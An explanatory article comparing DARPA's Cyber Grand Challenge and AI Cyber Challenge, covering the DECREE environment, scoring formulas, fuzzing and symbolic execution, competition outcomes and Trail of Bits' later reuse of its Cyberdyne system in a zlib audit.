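# Purpose-built environments and real codebases in automated security competitions: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

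## The two competitions and the terms needed to compare them

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) were competitions in which computers found and repaired software security flaws without human help. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the CGC from 2014 to 2016 and AIxCC from 2023 to 2025.

The two competitions differed most in the software the machines worked on. For the CGC, the organizers had programs written specially for the competition and ran them on DECREE, a restricted operating environment that DARPA (2014) described as incompatible with all other software. For AIxCC, they prepared tasks from existing open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The semifinal in August 2024 used five, according to DARPA (2024): the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), the automation server Jenkins, the web server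 Nginx, the database SQLite3 and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. The kernel is not among the 24 projects that Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) list in *SoK* as the basis for the scored tasks in the 2025 final.

### Flaws, source code and binaries

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner does not want. Suppose a programmer sets aside a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, with 16 bytes for a user's name, and the program copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A 200-letter name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever lies next to it, which may include the address where the program should continue after copying. Random letters there send the program to a meaningless address and crash it, but an attacker can choose bytes that send it to instructions they picked.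 The programmer can fix the mistake with a line or two of code that checks the length before copying.

This mistake, the buffer overflow, is the first flaw type listed in DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). DARPA's early sample task for AIxCC also used one, putting a buffer overflow disclosed in 2021 back into the Linux kernel. Trail of Bits, a New York security company that later competed in the final, describes the sample in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024).

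Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C or Java. For C, a compiler then translates the text into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Compilation removes much of the information that helps a reader understand the program. In the source, a buffer's size, such as 16, appears next to its name. The binary may contain only an instruction that moves a pointer by some number of bytes, so an analyst has to infer where one buffer ends and the next begins. The CGC gave its competitors compiled programs, called challenge binaries, while AIxCC gave its competitors source code in packages called challenge projects.

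### How a machine looks for flaws

Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on mutated inputs. The fuzzer flips bits, deletes pieces, splices old inputs together, and usually keeps any input that reaches new code as a starting point for more mutation. It would quickly produce the overlong name. Fuzzing takes little compute, and every crash comes with the input that caused it. But it has trouble getting past narrow checks. If a program continues only when the first four bytes equal a particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

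Symbolic execution handles that check easily. It treats the input as an unknown, like the x in an equation, follows one path through the program, and records the condition at each branch. A solver then looks for an input that meets all the conditions. But every branch can double the number of paths, and thirty independent branches give more than a billion. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) listed fuzz testing and symbolic execution among the semi-automated techniques that competitors were to improve and combine.

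Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code, came too late for the CGC. Given source code, a model can identify a function that never checks a length and draft an input to reach it. It can use variable names and comments, which a fuzzer ignores. It can also be wrong, so something still has to run the input to check the result. The AIxCC finalists also used older methods. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven ran fuzzers in parallel, and six used language models to write starting inputs for them, commonly as short Python scripts that generate the input.

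Both competitions used the term "cyber reasoning system" for a competitor's complete system for finding, proving and repairing flaws. The system had to be fully automatic, and DARPA enforced this in AIxCC by cutting teams off from the cloud accounts running their systems when a round opened.

### Proofs, harnesses, sanitizers and patches

A proof of vulnerability is an input or program that triggers a flaw in a way the scoring system can detect. Automatic scoring requires this kind of evidence, which the system can check by running code.

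The CGC final required stronger proof of a flaw than AIxCC did. In the CGC's qualifying event, a crash of the right kind was enough. In the final, a system had to either crash the target with agreed values in two of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots), one of which holds the address of the next instruction, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account by designers of the scoring, explains that the first stood in for taking over a machine and the second for stealing a secret. In AIxCC, any input that crashed the target project counted, according to *AIxCC recap* by the competitor lkmidas (2025). The 200-letter name would therefore have been enough in AIxCC, but in the CGC final a system would also have had to work out which letters overwrote the address and what to put there.

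A large project has no single obvious place to feed in test data, so testers use a harness, a small program that passes a block of bytes to one part of the codebase, such as the function that reads a PDF file. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counted as a vulnerability only if an input passed through a supplied harness could cause a crash, so even a serious flaw earned no points if no harness reached it. The harnesses were compatible with OSS-Fuzz, Google's public service for continuously testing open-source projects with generated inputs. Challenge binaries in the CGC needed no harness because they took their input straight from the network.

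Some flaws do no visible damage when triggered. For example, a 17-letter name overwrites a single byte, and the program may keep running normally. A sanitizer is code added during compilation that checks the program as it runs and stops it as soon as it does something unsafe, such as writing outside a buffer. For C projects, lkmidas mentions ASAN, which catches bad memory accesses, MSAN, which catches the use of memory before it has been given a value, and UBSAN, which catches operations whose result the C language leaves undefined. Java checks buffer limits itself, so Jazzer, the Java tool, looks for other problems, such as a file path that escapes its permitted folder.

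A patch is a change that removes the flaw and leaves the program working. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, as Price and colleagues point out, so both competitions ran functional tests on repaired software. CGC systems submitted a whole replacement binary, while AIxCC systems submitted a diff, a list of source lines to remove and add, which is how programmers normally exchange changes. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), a patch in the final had to address the root cause and break no functional tests. AIxCC systems could also earn points by judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was correct, and by grouping proofs, patches and warnings that concerned the same flaw.

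### Planted flaws and real flaws

A planted flaw, called "synthetic" in official AIxCC texts, is one that the organizers put into a program. A real flaw is one that was already in the software. Teams could earn points for either kind in the AIxCC final.

Organizers who plant a flaw know where it is and can prepare an input that triggers it, so when scoring a system they can count how many planted flaws it missed. They can't do this for the real flaws in a large codebase, because nobody has a full list of them.

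The distinction between the two is not always clear. The kernel overflow from 2021 was a real programmer's mistake, but it is a planted flaw in the sample task because the organizers put it back. The reverse occurred in the CGC. Its programs were custom-made to contain vulnerabilities, according to the documentation of *cb-multios*, a public repository of the challenge binaries. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive records that the competing systems detected and fixed "intended and unintended flaws". The unintended ones were programmers' real mistakes, though in programs that no one relied on.

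### The competitions side by side

Sources disagree about the length of the CGC final. DARPA's *CGC* summary page gives nearly twelve hours, but the event record in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* has start and end times about 9 hours and 13 minutes apart. The event record is the better source for the length of play because it logs these times to the second. The scored round of the AIxCC final opened in June 2025, according to DARPA's scoring guide, and the results came at the DEF CON hacking conference that August, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

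| | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Kickoff June 2014; qualifying event June 2015; final 4 August 2016 | Began 2023; semifinal August 2024; scored final round opened 26 June 2025; results 8 August 2025 |
| Target software | Programs written for the competition, running on DECREE | Versions of real open-source projects; the Linux kernel in the semifinal only |
| Language | C family | C and Java |
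| Source or binary | Compiled binaries for 32-bit Intel x86 processors | Source code |
| Format of the final | Attack and defense against rival systems | Find and repair, with no attacks on rivals |
| Duration of the final | About 9 hours 13 minutes, in 96 rounds | About 143 hours |
| Finalists | 7 | 7 |

The two durations do not measure how long a system had for one problem. In the CGC final, as many as 30 sets of challenge binaries could be in play at once, in rounds of at least four minutes. AIxCC released its tasks in seven phases, and each task had its own deadline. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole codebase and 6 hours when the search was limited to a recent change.

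The competition format affected what counted as a good patch. In the CGC final, each system defended its own server and attacked the other six. It could also download its rivals' replacement binaries and search them for remaining flaws, so an incomplete patch could expose a system to another attack. AIxCC systems did not interact directly, but the organizers recreated a little of the pressure from rivals by testing patches against proofs of vulnerability from all the teams.

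### Realism, scorability and transfer

Realism is how closely a competition matches ordinary software work. It has at least five parts, which can vary separately. The platform is the operating system and hardware on which the software runs. The codebase may be a working project with years of history or something written for the event. The flaws may be real, planted, or old ones restored. The tools may be those that developers already use, or may have to be built from scratch. Scoring pressure is whether points are gained or lost for things that would matter to someone running or maintaining the software.

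AIxCC was more realistic than the CGC by most of these measures, but not all. The CGC's platform and codebase were artificial, and most existing analysis tools did not work on its programs. But its scoring penalized side effects of patching that matter to operators of real services. A replacement binary lost points in the final if it increased running time or memory use by more than 5 percent, a threshold that Price and colleagues took from industry requirements for security products. Installing it also took the service offline for a round. The AIxCC final rewarded fast, accurate submissions, and the scoring formula that Zhang and colleagues set out has no penalty for patches that slow the program down.

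Scorability is how far results can be judged automatically, repeatably and fairly. Price and colleagues wanted scoring that favored no particular method, resisted collusion, reproduced real-world pressures and needed no expert judgment, because machines would submit far more work than people could grade. These aims conflict. A maintainer reviewing a patch considers whether it fixes the cause, suits the rest of the code and will still be understandable in five years, while a referee program can check that the crash is gone and the tests still pass. The AIxCC rules allowed human review after the round, which gives up some automation to catch faulty patches that pass the tests.

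Transfer is the use of a competition's systems, methods or data on software outside the competition. DARPA wanted transfer from both competitions. Price and colleagues hoped the CGC would produce prototypes that industry could readily adopt, and the AIxCC guide lists software for real-world use among its objectives. Other products of a competition can transfer besides the winning system. Just before the CGC final, Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) suggested that the competition's most useful product might be its collection of flawed programs.

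Any difference in transfer between the two competitions is hard to attribute to realism alone. AIxCC took place nearly a decade later, and its competitors had language models that the CGC's did not. It also required finalists to release their systems as open source to compete and collect prizes, which would have made adoption easier whatever code the competition used.

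## DECREE, the purpose-built environment of the Cyber Grand Challenge

DECREE stands for DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment, according to *What is DECREE?*, a guide by LegitBS, the organizers of the DEF CON hacking contest. DARPA's developers built it as an open-source extension of Linux. But in its FAQ, DARPA called DECREE a specification, a description of the services programs can request from the system, and treated the Linux version as one implementation. This distinction mattered later, when the organizers had trouble getting steady time measurements on Linux and, according to Price and colleagues, converted the whole competition infrastructure to FreeBSD, another operating system.

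### The seven system calls

A program must ask the operating system to send data over a network or provide more memory, and each such request is called a system call. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) write in *Mechanical Phish* that Linux has more than 300 system calls and DECREE had seven. They belonged to Shellphish, a team based at the University of California at Santa Barbara, whose system, also called Mechanical Phish, came third in the final.

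| DECREE call | What it does | Nearest Linux call |
|---|---|---|
| terminate | Ends the program | exit |
| transmit | Sends bytes from memory over a connection | send |
| receive | Reads arriving bytes into memory | recv |
| fdwait | Waits until a connection is ready or a time limit passes | select |
| allocate | Reserves a block of memory | mmap |
| deallocate | Gives a block of memory back | munmap |
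| random | Fills a stretch of memory with random bytes | getrandom |

None of DECREE's seven system calls could open a file, start a thread or create a second process. A challenge binary could answer network connections but not open them. DECREE started a fresh copy of the program for each connection and discarded it when the connection closed, so nothing done in one connection could affect the next. Separate programs could not communicate through shared memory.

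DECREE also had no signals. On Linux, a program can name a function to run when the system reports a fault, such as a write to forbidden memory. The qualifier counted a crash as proof of a flaw, so signals would have offered an easy way to pass it by making a patched program exit quietly whenever it was about to crash. Shellphish (2016) listed this trick in its DEF CON slides but crossed it off because DECREE had no signal handling.

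Most C programs rely on a standard library for routine work such as copying text. DECREE had none, and DARPA declined to standardize a substitute. Each binary contained all the code it needed, so competitors could not count on recognizing the same copying function from one binary to the next.

Some challenges consisted of several binaries, which DECREE launched together and connected by channels. The binaries communicated over these channels with the ordinary receive and transmit calls. DARPA allowed multiple binaries so that challenge writers could include flaws that arise when several processes run at once. The organizers called each complete challenge a challenge set, whether it had one binary or several.

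### Why DARPA made it incompatible

DARPA presented the incompatibility partly as a safety measure. The competitors were building machines that would write working attacks without supervision, and an attack on a DECREE program had no target outside the competition. This safeguard did not extend to the methods for producing attacks, which DARPA wanted to spread.

The FAQ also gives a scientific reason, which is that DARPA wanted all the knowledge a system used during an event to come from automatic reasoning. If the targets had been ordinary web servers, a team could have loaded its system with what people already knew about web protocols or particular operating systems. So the challenge binaries used protocols that nobody had seen before, and a system had to work out from the machine code what input a program expected.

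DARPA chose the familiar 32-bit Intel x86 instruction set for the binaries "for the purpose of maximizing accessibility and participation". Researchers had studied it for decades and had tools that could decode it, so a university group could start on the analysis straight away.

### What the restrictions did for program analysis

Symbolic execution, which nearly every competitor used, works well until the program makes a system call, because the call's effect lies outside the program's code. When a Linux program opens a settings file, for example, the analysis tool needs to know whether the file exists, what it contains, whether the program has permission to read it, and what happens if permission is denied. Developers have to model each call by hand, which Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe as tedious engineering that DARPA spared the teams.

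With DECREE, a tool could simulate the entire operating system. It could replace `receive` with a read from a list of unknown bytes and `transmit` with a write to another list, which let it keep a whole network conversation in its own memory. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many members of the team thought DECREE was the biggest single factor in making the competition possible with the technology of the time.

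DECREE programs were also repeatable. LegitBS compares them to a pure mathematical function because, given the same starting conditions and inputs, a binary executes the same instructions, accesses the same memory and produces the same output. The guide describes the lack of files as a tradeoff for this repeatability. Even the random call was repeatable, because the organizers supplied its bytes from a pseudorandom generator, which yields the same sequence whenever it is given the same starting number, or seed.

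Repeatability helps a machine turn a crash into an attack. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads a name into a 20-byte buffer without checking its length. The address where the program should continue is stored just after the buffer. A fuzzer finds a long name that crashes the program. Mechanical Phish then follows the program through the same crash, treating every input byte as an unknown, and finds that the next instruction's address equals bytes 21 to 24 of the name. It adds two conditions: the first 20 bytes must be the attacker's instructions, and the next four must be the address where those instructions are stored. A solver then produces the attack, a name that meets both conditions. If the program took a different path on each run, the conditions recorded on one run might not hold on the next.

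To find leaks of secret data, Shellphish used a version of the idea that needed less computation. The system reran the program on inputs it already had and treated only the secret page of memory as unknown. If an unknown value turned up in the program's output, the program had leaked part of the secret.

The programs were easier to analyze than most commercial software. Nearly all the qualifier's binaries were compiled without optimizations, so the machine code followed the source fairly closely. Most were small, and few used tricks to hide how they worked. The team's patching tool, Ramblr, depended on this simplicity. It converted a binary back into editable assembly code, which meant deciding whether each number in the file was a memory address or plain data. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues did not expect satisfactory results on large or complex programs, where that decision is harder. They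 compared the CGC to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which was held in the desert with vehicles that would have performed poorly in a city.

DECREE made some work harder. Programs could not start or debug another process, so a patch could not include a supervisor that watched the program as it ran. Some of DARPA's tools required a modified kernel and ran only on a 32-bit virtual machine, and Shellphish needed several person-weeks to fit those machines into its computing cluster.

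### What stayed realistic

The competitors had no source code and no description of the programs' protocols, as is often the case for analysts who examine commercial software. Some qualifier binaries came with a short recording of network traffic, but DARPA did not promise that the recordings were complete. For the final, DARPA told the challenge authors to raise the difficulty and confirmed that programs would include features that had troubled systems in the qualifier, such as one-time values that a client must read and send back correctly.

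The flaws were ordinary kinds of programming mistakes. As a starting point for competitors, DARPA published 39 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of such mistakes. The list includes buffer overflows, the use of memory after the program has released it, and arithmetic that wraps around past the largest number a variable can hold, all of which occur in C programs on any operating system.

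Some challenge authors rebuilt famous flaws inside DECREE. One challenge is based on how Windows loaded icons for shortcut files, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CROMU 00096*, a page in the competition archive. An attacker could make Windows run code from a USB stick as soon as the user opened its folder, and Microsoft's 2010 fix contained an error that still let a carefully chosen file name through. DECREE had no files, so the author wrote a small file system in memory. Shellphish lists two more historical cases from the final, based on the SQL Slammer worm and the crackaddr flaw, and reports that Mechanical Phish produced reliable attacks for both.

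Other programs were unlike any software in use. Yan's *Challenge Information* describes a text game set inside a challenge binary, in which the player guides a character named Bob past seven "portals," one for each system call.

The final's network was more realistic than its programs. DARPA's rules placed each system in the position "of a real world network defender". The system could replace programs and filter traffic, but it could not change the operating system or hardware. All of a team's services ran on one host behind one network device. One competitor found that a demanding filter on this device slowed every service, and requested a separate virtual device for each. DARPA refused, replying that load and competition for resources were real-world constraints and that it would make no late changes that produced "a less realistic Challenge".

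### What the organizers could measure

Every challenge author had to supply a flawed program, an attack for each planted flaw, a version of the program with the flaws repaired, and a generator that could produce thousands of test cases. Each test case contained an input and the logic for deciding whether the response was correct. Price and colleagues describe the tests as, in effect, a specification that a machine could check. For the qualifier, DARPA promised to run at least 1,000 tests on each replacement binary, each over its own connection. Because every connection got a fresh copy of the program, one failed test could not corrupt the memory of the next.

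The same tests measured speed and memory use. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* explains how competitors could estimate their results by dividing the replacement program's total processor time over all the tests by the reference program's total and subtracting one. If the reference took 2 seconds and the replacement 2.3, the overhead was 15 percent. For official scores, the organizers used the human-repaired program as the reference, so a system did not lose points for overhead that an expert's patch also added. Their timer stopped when a program entered a system call and restarted when the call returned, so it counted only the program's own work.

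The competition had to measure whether a system had found a flaw, but DARPA declined to define "flaw". In its FAQ, DARPA says only that an input from the network proves a flaw when it causes an effect that the competition's instruments can detect. This removed human judgment from the scoring, but the score could not distinguish one flaw from another.

In the qualifier, the detectable effect was a crash caused by an illegal memory access or an illegal instruction. In the final, an attack had to show control by either crashing the target with agreed values in two registers or leaking four bytes from the secret page. A random overflow produces a crash but is very unlikely to put the agreed values in both registers. The referee filled the secret page with new pseudorandom bytes each time the target started, so an attacker could not reuse bytes from an earlier leak.

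The higher standard made a large difference. Team Shellphish reports that Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 of the final's binaries but produced attacks for only 15 challenge sets. Programming errors in the system caused part of this gap. The team also found that a fixed collection of attack techniques was not enough, because a human attacker often prepares a program's memory with several harmless requests before triggering the flaw. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this.

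Competing systems never connected to each other directly. They uploaded attacks, and the organizers' machines launched them up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a service, so the organizers controlled what ran and when. The organizers chose the seed for the final's random numbers by a public calculation that combined a phrase from each of the seven teams with one from DARPA. DARPA published an encrypted commitment to its phrase a week before the teams' deadline, so it could not change the phrase after seeing theirs.

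The organizers also ran every submission in a simulated copy of the competition to catch attacks on the scoring system. They found none, according to *CGC Monitor* (Thompson and Vidas, 2018), a talk by two members of the organizing team. The simulator could run programs backward from a successful attack, and Thompson used it afterward to identify the flaw each attack used. The final's 82 challenge sets contained 109 intended flaws, and competitors proved 20 sets vulnerable. In half of those, the attack was not the one the challenge's author had in mind. Six involved flaws the author did not know about, and four used the intended flaw in an unexpected way. Automatic scoring accepted all of them because it checked only the attack's effect.

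### The scoring formula

Both events used the same basic formula for each challenge:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability measured whether the replacement program still worked and how much it had slowed down. Security measured whether it withstood attacks, and evaluation rewarded proofs of vulnerability. Price and colleagues multiplied the three scores so that a system could not win by excelling at just one.

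| | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1: the lower of a functionality score and a performance score | The same, with delay from network filters included |
| Extra time or memory allowed without penalty | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Extra file size allowed without penalty | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Security | 0 if the program blocked none of the author's attacks; otherwise 1 + (reference + consensus) / 2 | 2 if no rival's attack succeeded that round; otherwise 1 |
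| Evaluation | 2 if the system's own proof worked; otherwise 1 | 1 + the fraction of rivals successfully attacked |

In the qualifier, "reference" was the fraction of the author's attacks that the replacement blocked. "Consensus" was 1 if the replacement blocked every attack submitted by other teams, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if a system's replacement binary worked perfectly and blocked all the author's attacks but failed to block one from a rival, its availability was 1 and its security was 1 + (1 + 0) / 2 = 1.5. If its own proof against the original program worked, its evaluation was 2 and its score was 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. Blocking the rival's attack too would have raised the score to the maximum of 4. A perfect defense earned 2 without a proof. A system with a working proof but no defense earned nothing, because the three values were multiplied and its security was zero.

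In the final, a system that was fully available and suffered no successful attack scored 1 for availability and 2 for security. If its proofs succeeded against three of its six rivals, it scored 1 + 3/6 = 1.5 for evaluation, and its score for that service in that round was 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. The organizers multiplied these scores by 100 and added them up over all services and rounds, so this one would have counted for 300 points.

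The designers wanted to treat different methods fairly, so none of these terms depends on how a system found or repaired a flaw. They penalized slow or bloated patches to keep the competition relevant to the real world, where overhead had kept many security products out of use.

Some of the stranger scoring rules were meant to prevent collusion. More than 100 teams took part in the qualifying phase over the internet, and a dishonest team could have registered several puppet teams. In one scheme that DARPA describes, the puppets put a secret marker in all their attacks, and the main team blocks any input containing it. If the security score depended on the number of attacks blocked, the main team would score highly without repairing anything. DARPA therefore made consensus all or nothing and required the replacement to block at least one of the author's attacks. It also accepted only one proof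 per challenge, because a system could otherwise submit thousands of variations on the same overflow, and the scoring software could not distinguish them from proofs of different flaws.

The designers tested the formula by imagining teams that only attacked, only defended or did nothing. A team that returned the original program scored zero in the qualifier, but in the final it earned 200 points per service in each round without a successful attack and 100 in each round with one. The scores changed because the final dropped the author's attacks. Systems could replace their programs repeatedly in the final, so the designers expected those attacks to stop working after the first round.

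### What doing nothing was worth

The qualifier gave systems 24 hours to handle 131 unfamiliar binaries. The final had 82 challenge sets over 96 rounds. Team Shellphish counted 95 rounds, but the analyst fuzyll (2016) found 96 records, numbered 0 to 95, in DARPA's raw score data. In the same data, at most 15 challenge sets were in play at once, half the number the rules allowed.

From these records, fuzyll calculated how a hypothetical system that never patched or attacked would have scored. It would have finished third and won $750,000.

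| System | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| Imaginary system that did nothing | | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 |

Team Shellphish made a harsher calculation, which assumed that a service stayed compromised in every round after the first successful attack on it. The idle system still came third, with 255,678 points. Both calculations could overstate the idle system's score, since an attack that failed against six patched rivals might have worked on an unpatched one. Team Shellphish thought this unlikely to matter much because ForAllSecure had patched only 10 binaries.

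The points gained and lost by patching explain most of the result. A healthy service that nobody had broken into earned 200 points a round. Replacing it took it offline for a round, which lost those 200 points even if the patch was flawless. A successful attack lost the defender 100 points a round, so a patch for a service not yet under attack had to prevent successful attacks in more than two rounds to save more points than it lost. But successful attacks were rare, occurring in only 259 (18 percent) of the 1,422 combinations of service and round implied by the totals in fuzyll's table. A hypothetical system that lost no points to attacks or downtime would have earned 284,400 points and beaten Mayhem without finding any flaws.

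Mayhem's performance also supports this. It won even though it captured its last secret in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. Its services kept running and earning points.

Shellphish expected competitors to break about 70 percent of the challenges, roughly the proportion that systems had crashed in the qualifier, so its system, Mechanical Phish, patched nearly everything as soon as it could. Competitors broke 24 percent. The team estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime. It also estimated that it would have scored 271,506 points and finished first if it had patched each service only after attacking rivals' copies of it, assuming that the other systems would have behaved the same way.

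fuzyll defended the design and took the result as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the systems were. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* also cautioned against blaming DARPA, since the idle system's rank depended on the scores that the teams happened to achieve. Both points are fair, but the final still revealed less about defense than the qualifier had. For the 62 challenge sets that nobody broke, its scores contain no evidence that any patch worked. Price and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the authors' attacks might have encouraged more patching and shown the systems' abilities better. Relying on real opponents made the final more like actual network defense, where many flaws go unexploited, and left the organizers with less to measure.

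### Attacks and filters

Launching an attack carried no penalty, so some teams attacked even when they had no working method. One system guessed the secret bytes at random as a fallback, and it guessed correctly once. On at least two occasions, it replaced a working attack with a guess and stopped scoring.

Another team put infinite loops in its attacks. After an attack had read the secret and scored, the loop kept the target running, which used up processor time on the host and slowed the victim's other services. The organizers had limited the number of attacks to prevent teams from flooding one another, but had not anticipated this tactic. Price and colleagues did not measure whether the loops lowered anyone's score. They thought the tactic had merit because at least two teams had badly slowed their own services with faulty patches.

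By contrast, hardly any teams used network filters. The designers had expected teams to shift work onto the network device to avoid penalties on their programs, so they also penalized the delay that filters added to each connection. Teams could not estimate this delay in advance, and most gave up on filters. The few they used were simple rules that cut off connections containing what looked like a reference to the secret page. DARPA had defended the shared device as a realistic part of the challenge, but because of the penalty, the final produced little evidence about automatic network defense.

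### Patches that left the flaw in place

The designers hoped that limits on time and memory would push systems toward small, targeted repairs. A general defense, such as checking every jump in the program, usually uses more of both than adding one missing length check. But many challenge binaries were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero. To reduce this effect, the organizers padded every binary with an embedded PDF file and a routine that read through it at startup. Teams discovered that they could delete both, and they used the time and memory this saved for general defenses.

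Mechanical Phish also applied optimizations that the original compiler had left out, which freed more time and memory. Its patching tool did not use knowledge of the particular flaw. For example, it encrypted return addresses, which left an overflow in place but stopped it from redirecting the program to a place the attacker chose. Thompson and Vidas say that competitors' patches were generic and didn't really fix the bugs, so they gave no clue to which flaw an attack had used. DARPA's rules permitted such patches, since security depended only on whether attacks succeeded.

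The rule that let rivals download each other's patches was supposed to expose weak ones. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident. Systems instead added traps to their patches. One team added an obvious buffer overflow that rivals could exploit in their own test environments but never reach on the competition hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Shellphish included an instruction that froze QEMU, a widely used emulator, and the patch froze the organizers' visualization system during the event. Shellphish also added a back door in case a rival adopted its patch. The team considered rivals' binaries too dangerous for its heavier analysis tools and examined them only briefly.

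### Noise and secrecy in the measurements

The organizers wanted a round repeated with the same inputs to give the same scores. They nearly achieved this for processor time, but total elapsed time also depends on how the operating system schedules programs and how the network behaves. Many services finished so quickly that even tiny delays added a large percentage to their elapsed time. Price and colleagues advise other organizers not to use elapsed time as a measure at all.

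Some variation affected the scores. In the first round of each challenge, before anyone could install a patch, every team was running the same program and should have had the same availability. Team Shellphish found averages that ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for itself. It also saw services interfere with one another. In round 39 it patched one program, and the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed. In fuzyll's table, Mechanical Phish earns 2,792 points in round 39 and 1,048 in round 40. The system responded by withdrawing its patches, which caused more downtime. Two other teams told Shellphish about similar trouble. Price and colleagues describe another system that withdrew good patches because an unrelated service was overloading the shared host, so the contention that DARPA had kept for realism was probably part of the cause.

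Teams also had to guess how the penalties worked. DARPA withheld the exact performance curve for the final to discourage gaming, but offered practice sessions in which teams could observe their scores. These were unannounced and lasted about 30 minutes, enough for five rounds. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argue that secrecy makes sense when people can adapt during a contest, but these machines had to run without changes. One of the teams that crashed the most programs in the qualifier had already missed the final because its patches were too slow. Price and colleagues concluded that some teams had modeled the measurements incorrectly because of the ambiguity, and that a penalty can influence competitors as intended only if they know what it measures.

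Team Shellphish calculated that swapping the best and worst luck in first-round availability would offset a 3.2 percent difference in total score. Mayhem led Xandra by slightly less, about 3.1 percent, but their first-round averages were almost equal (0.9978 and 0.9973). Shellphish concluded that the measured differences could not have cost Mayhem first place. Second and third place were 2.9 percent apart, and the gaps between third, fourth, fifth and sixth were all below 2 percent.

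## What became of the Cyber Grand Challenge systems and programs after 2016

Anyone who wanted to use a CGC system on ordinary software had to add support for what DECREE left out. Trail of Bits gave the most detailed account of doing this, with its system Cyberdyne. Cyberdyne competed in the qualifier as the company's own entry and in the final as the flaw-finding part of DeepRed's Rubeus, which came fourth.

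Cyberdyne found flaws in 65 of the qualifier's 131 programs, the second-highest total, but finished ninth because its patched programs ran slowly, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). Its patcher translated each binary into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler, added memory checks and translated the result back. Trail of Bits had measured a median of 33 percent extra processor time for its slowest method, but DARPA measured 76 percent. The company said its patcher would also work on real software, but it took the flaw finder to customers instead.

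### Moving Linux programs into DECREE

Cyberdyne searched for flaws by generating and combining program inputs. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) explain in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* that a fuzzer and a symbolic executor produced inputs, a third component spliced existing ones together, and a fourth kept a small set that reached all the code covered so far and fed it back to the others. They illustrate splicing with a program that asks for the player's name and then presents a maze. An overlong name crashes the program, but only on the high-score screen, which appears after the player solves the maze. Splicing an input that contains the long name with one that contains the solution produces the crash.

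This method works on any operating system, but the way Cyberdyne ran programs depended on DECREE. The fuzzer's simulation of DECREE let one process run a program about a million times an hour, and extending it to Linux would have taken much more work. Trail of Bits therefore left most of Cyberdyne unchanged and rebuilt Linux programs to run on DECREE.

| What a Linux program expects | What DECREE offered | What Trail of Bits did |
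|---|---|---|
| A standard library | None | Assembled one from open-source libraries and code in the challenge binaries |
| Files | None | Modeled standard input and output closely and used simpler substitutes elsewhere |
| Threads and new processes | None | Made most of these calls report success or "not implemented" |
| A clock | None | Supplied a time near the present that never ran backward |
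| Test data for a library function | A network connection to a complete program | Wrote a harness for each function under test |

The engineers compiled each program and all its libraries into a single LLVM module and removed unused code. They could also tell the compiler to avoid instructions that the symbolic executor handled badly. These steps simplified real programs before they reached Cyberdyne and made them more like the binaries it had trained on.

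This approach gave up one of the contest's realistic features, which was working without source code. Cyberdyne had analyzed only binaries in the CGC, but Trail of Bits needed the source code to rebuild a program for DECREE. Programs that depended on graphics or shared memory could not be ported. Goodman and Dinaburg answer that the components most worth testing, such as file parsers and compression libraries, can usually be ported.

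It also brought people back into the process. For each new target, an engineer had to find the libraries it used, adapt its build scripts, and turn off threading and handwritten processor-specific code. The engineer then had to write the harnesses, which required knowing how the library was meant to be used. Cyberdyne could not recover that information from machine code, and if it was written down at all, it was in the library's documentation.

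The company's accounts of this work differ. In its report on the audit described below, the company says Cyberdyne was "extended to operate on Linux binaries", while Goodman and Dinaburg write in their 2018 article that they moved the programs instead. Dinaburg helped write both. The article is the better guide because it explains the steps in detail.

### The zlib audit

In August 2016 Mozilla hired Trail of Bits to audit zlib, a compression library built into most software that compresses data. Goodman and Dinaburg believe this was the first paid automated security audit. Trail of Bits had already used Cyberdyne on another real library in January 2016, to help settle a $1,000 bet about libotr, a library for secure messaging, according to the company's *2016 Year in Review* (2017).

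The zlib audit took two consultants a total of five days' work. *Zlib Automated Security Assessment* (Dinaburg and Cuoq, 2016) describes harnesses for four functions: one that compresses data in memory, one that decompresses it, and two that read and write compressed files. Cyberdyne ran on each function for two weeks on a 48-core machine, or about 64,500 core-hours in all. Mozilla paid 20 percent of the usual price for such work, according to Trail of Bits' *Automated Code Audit's First Customer* (2016).

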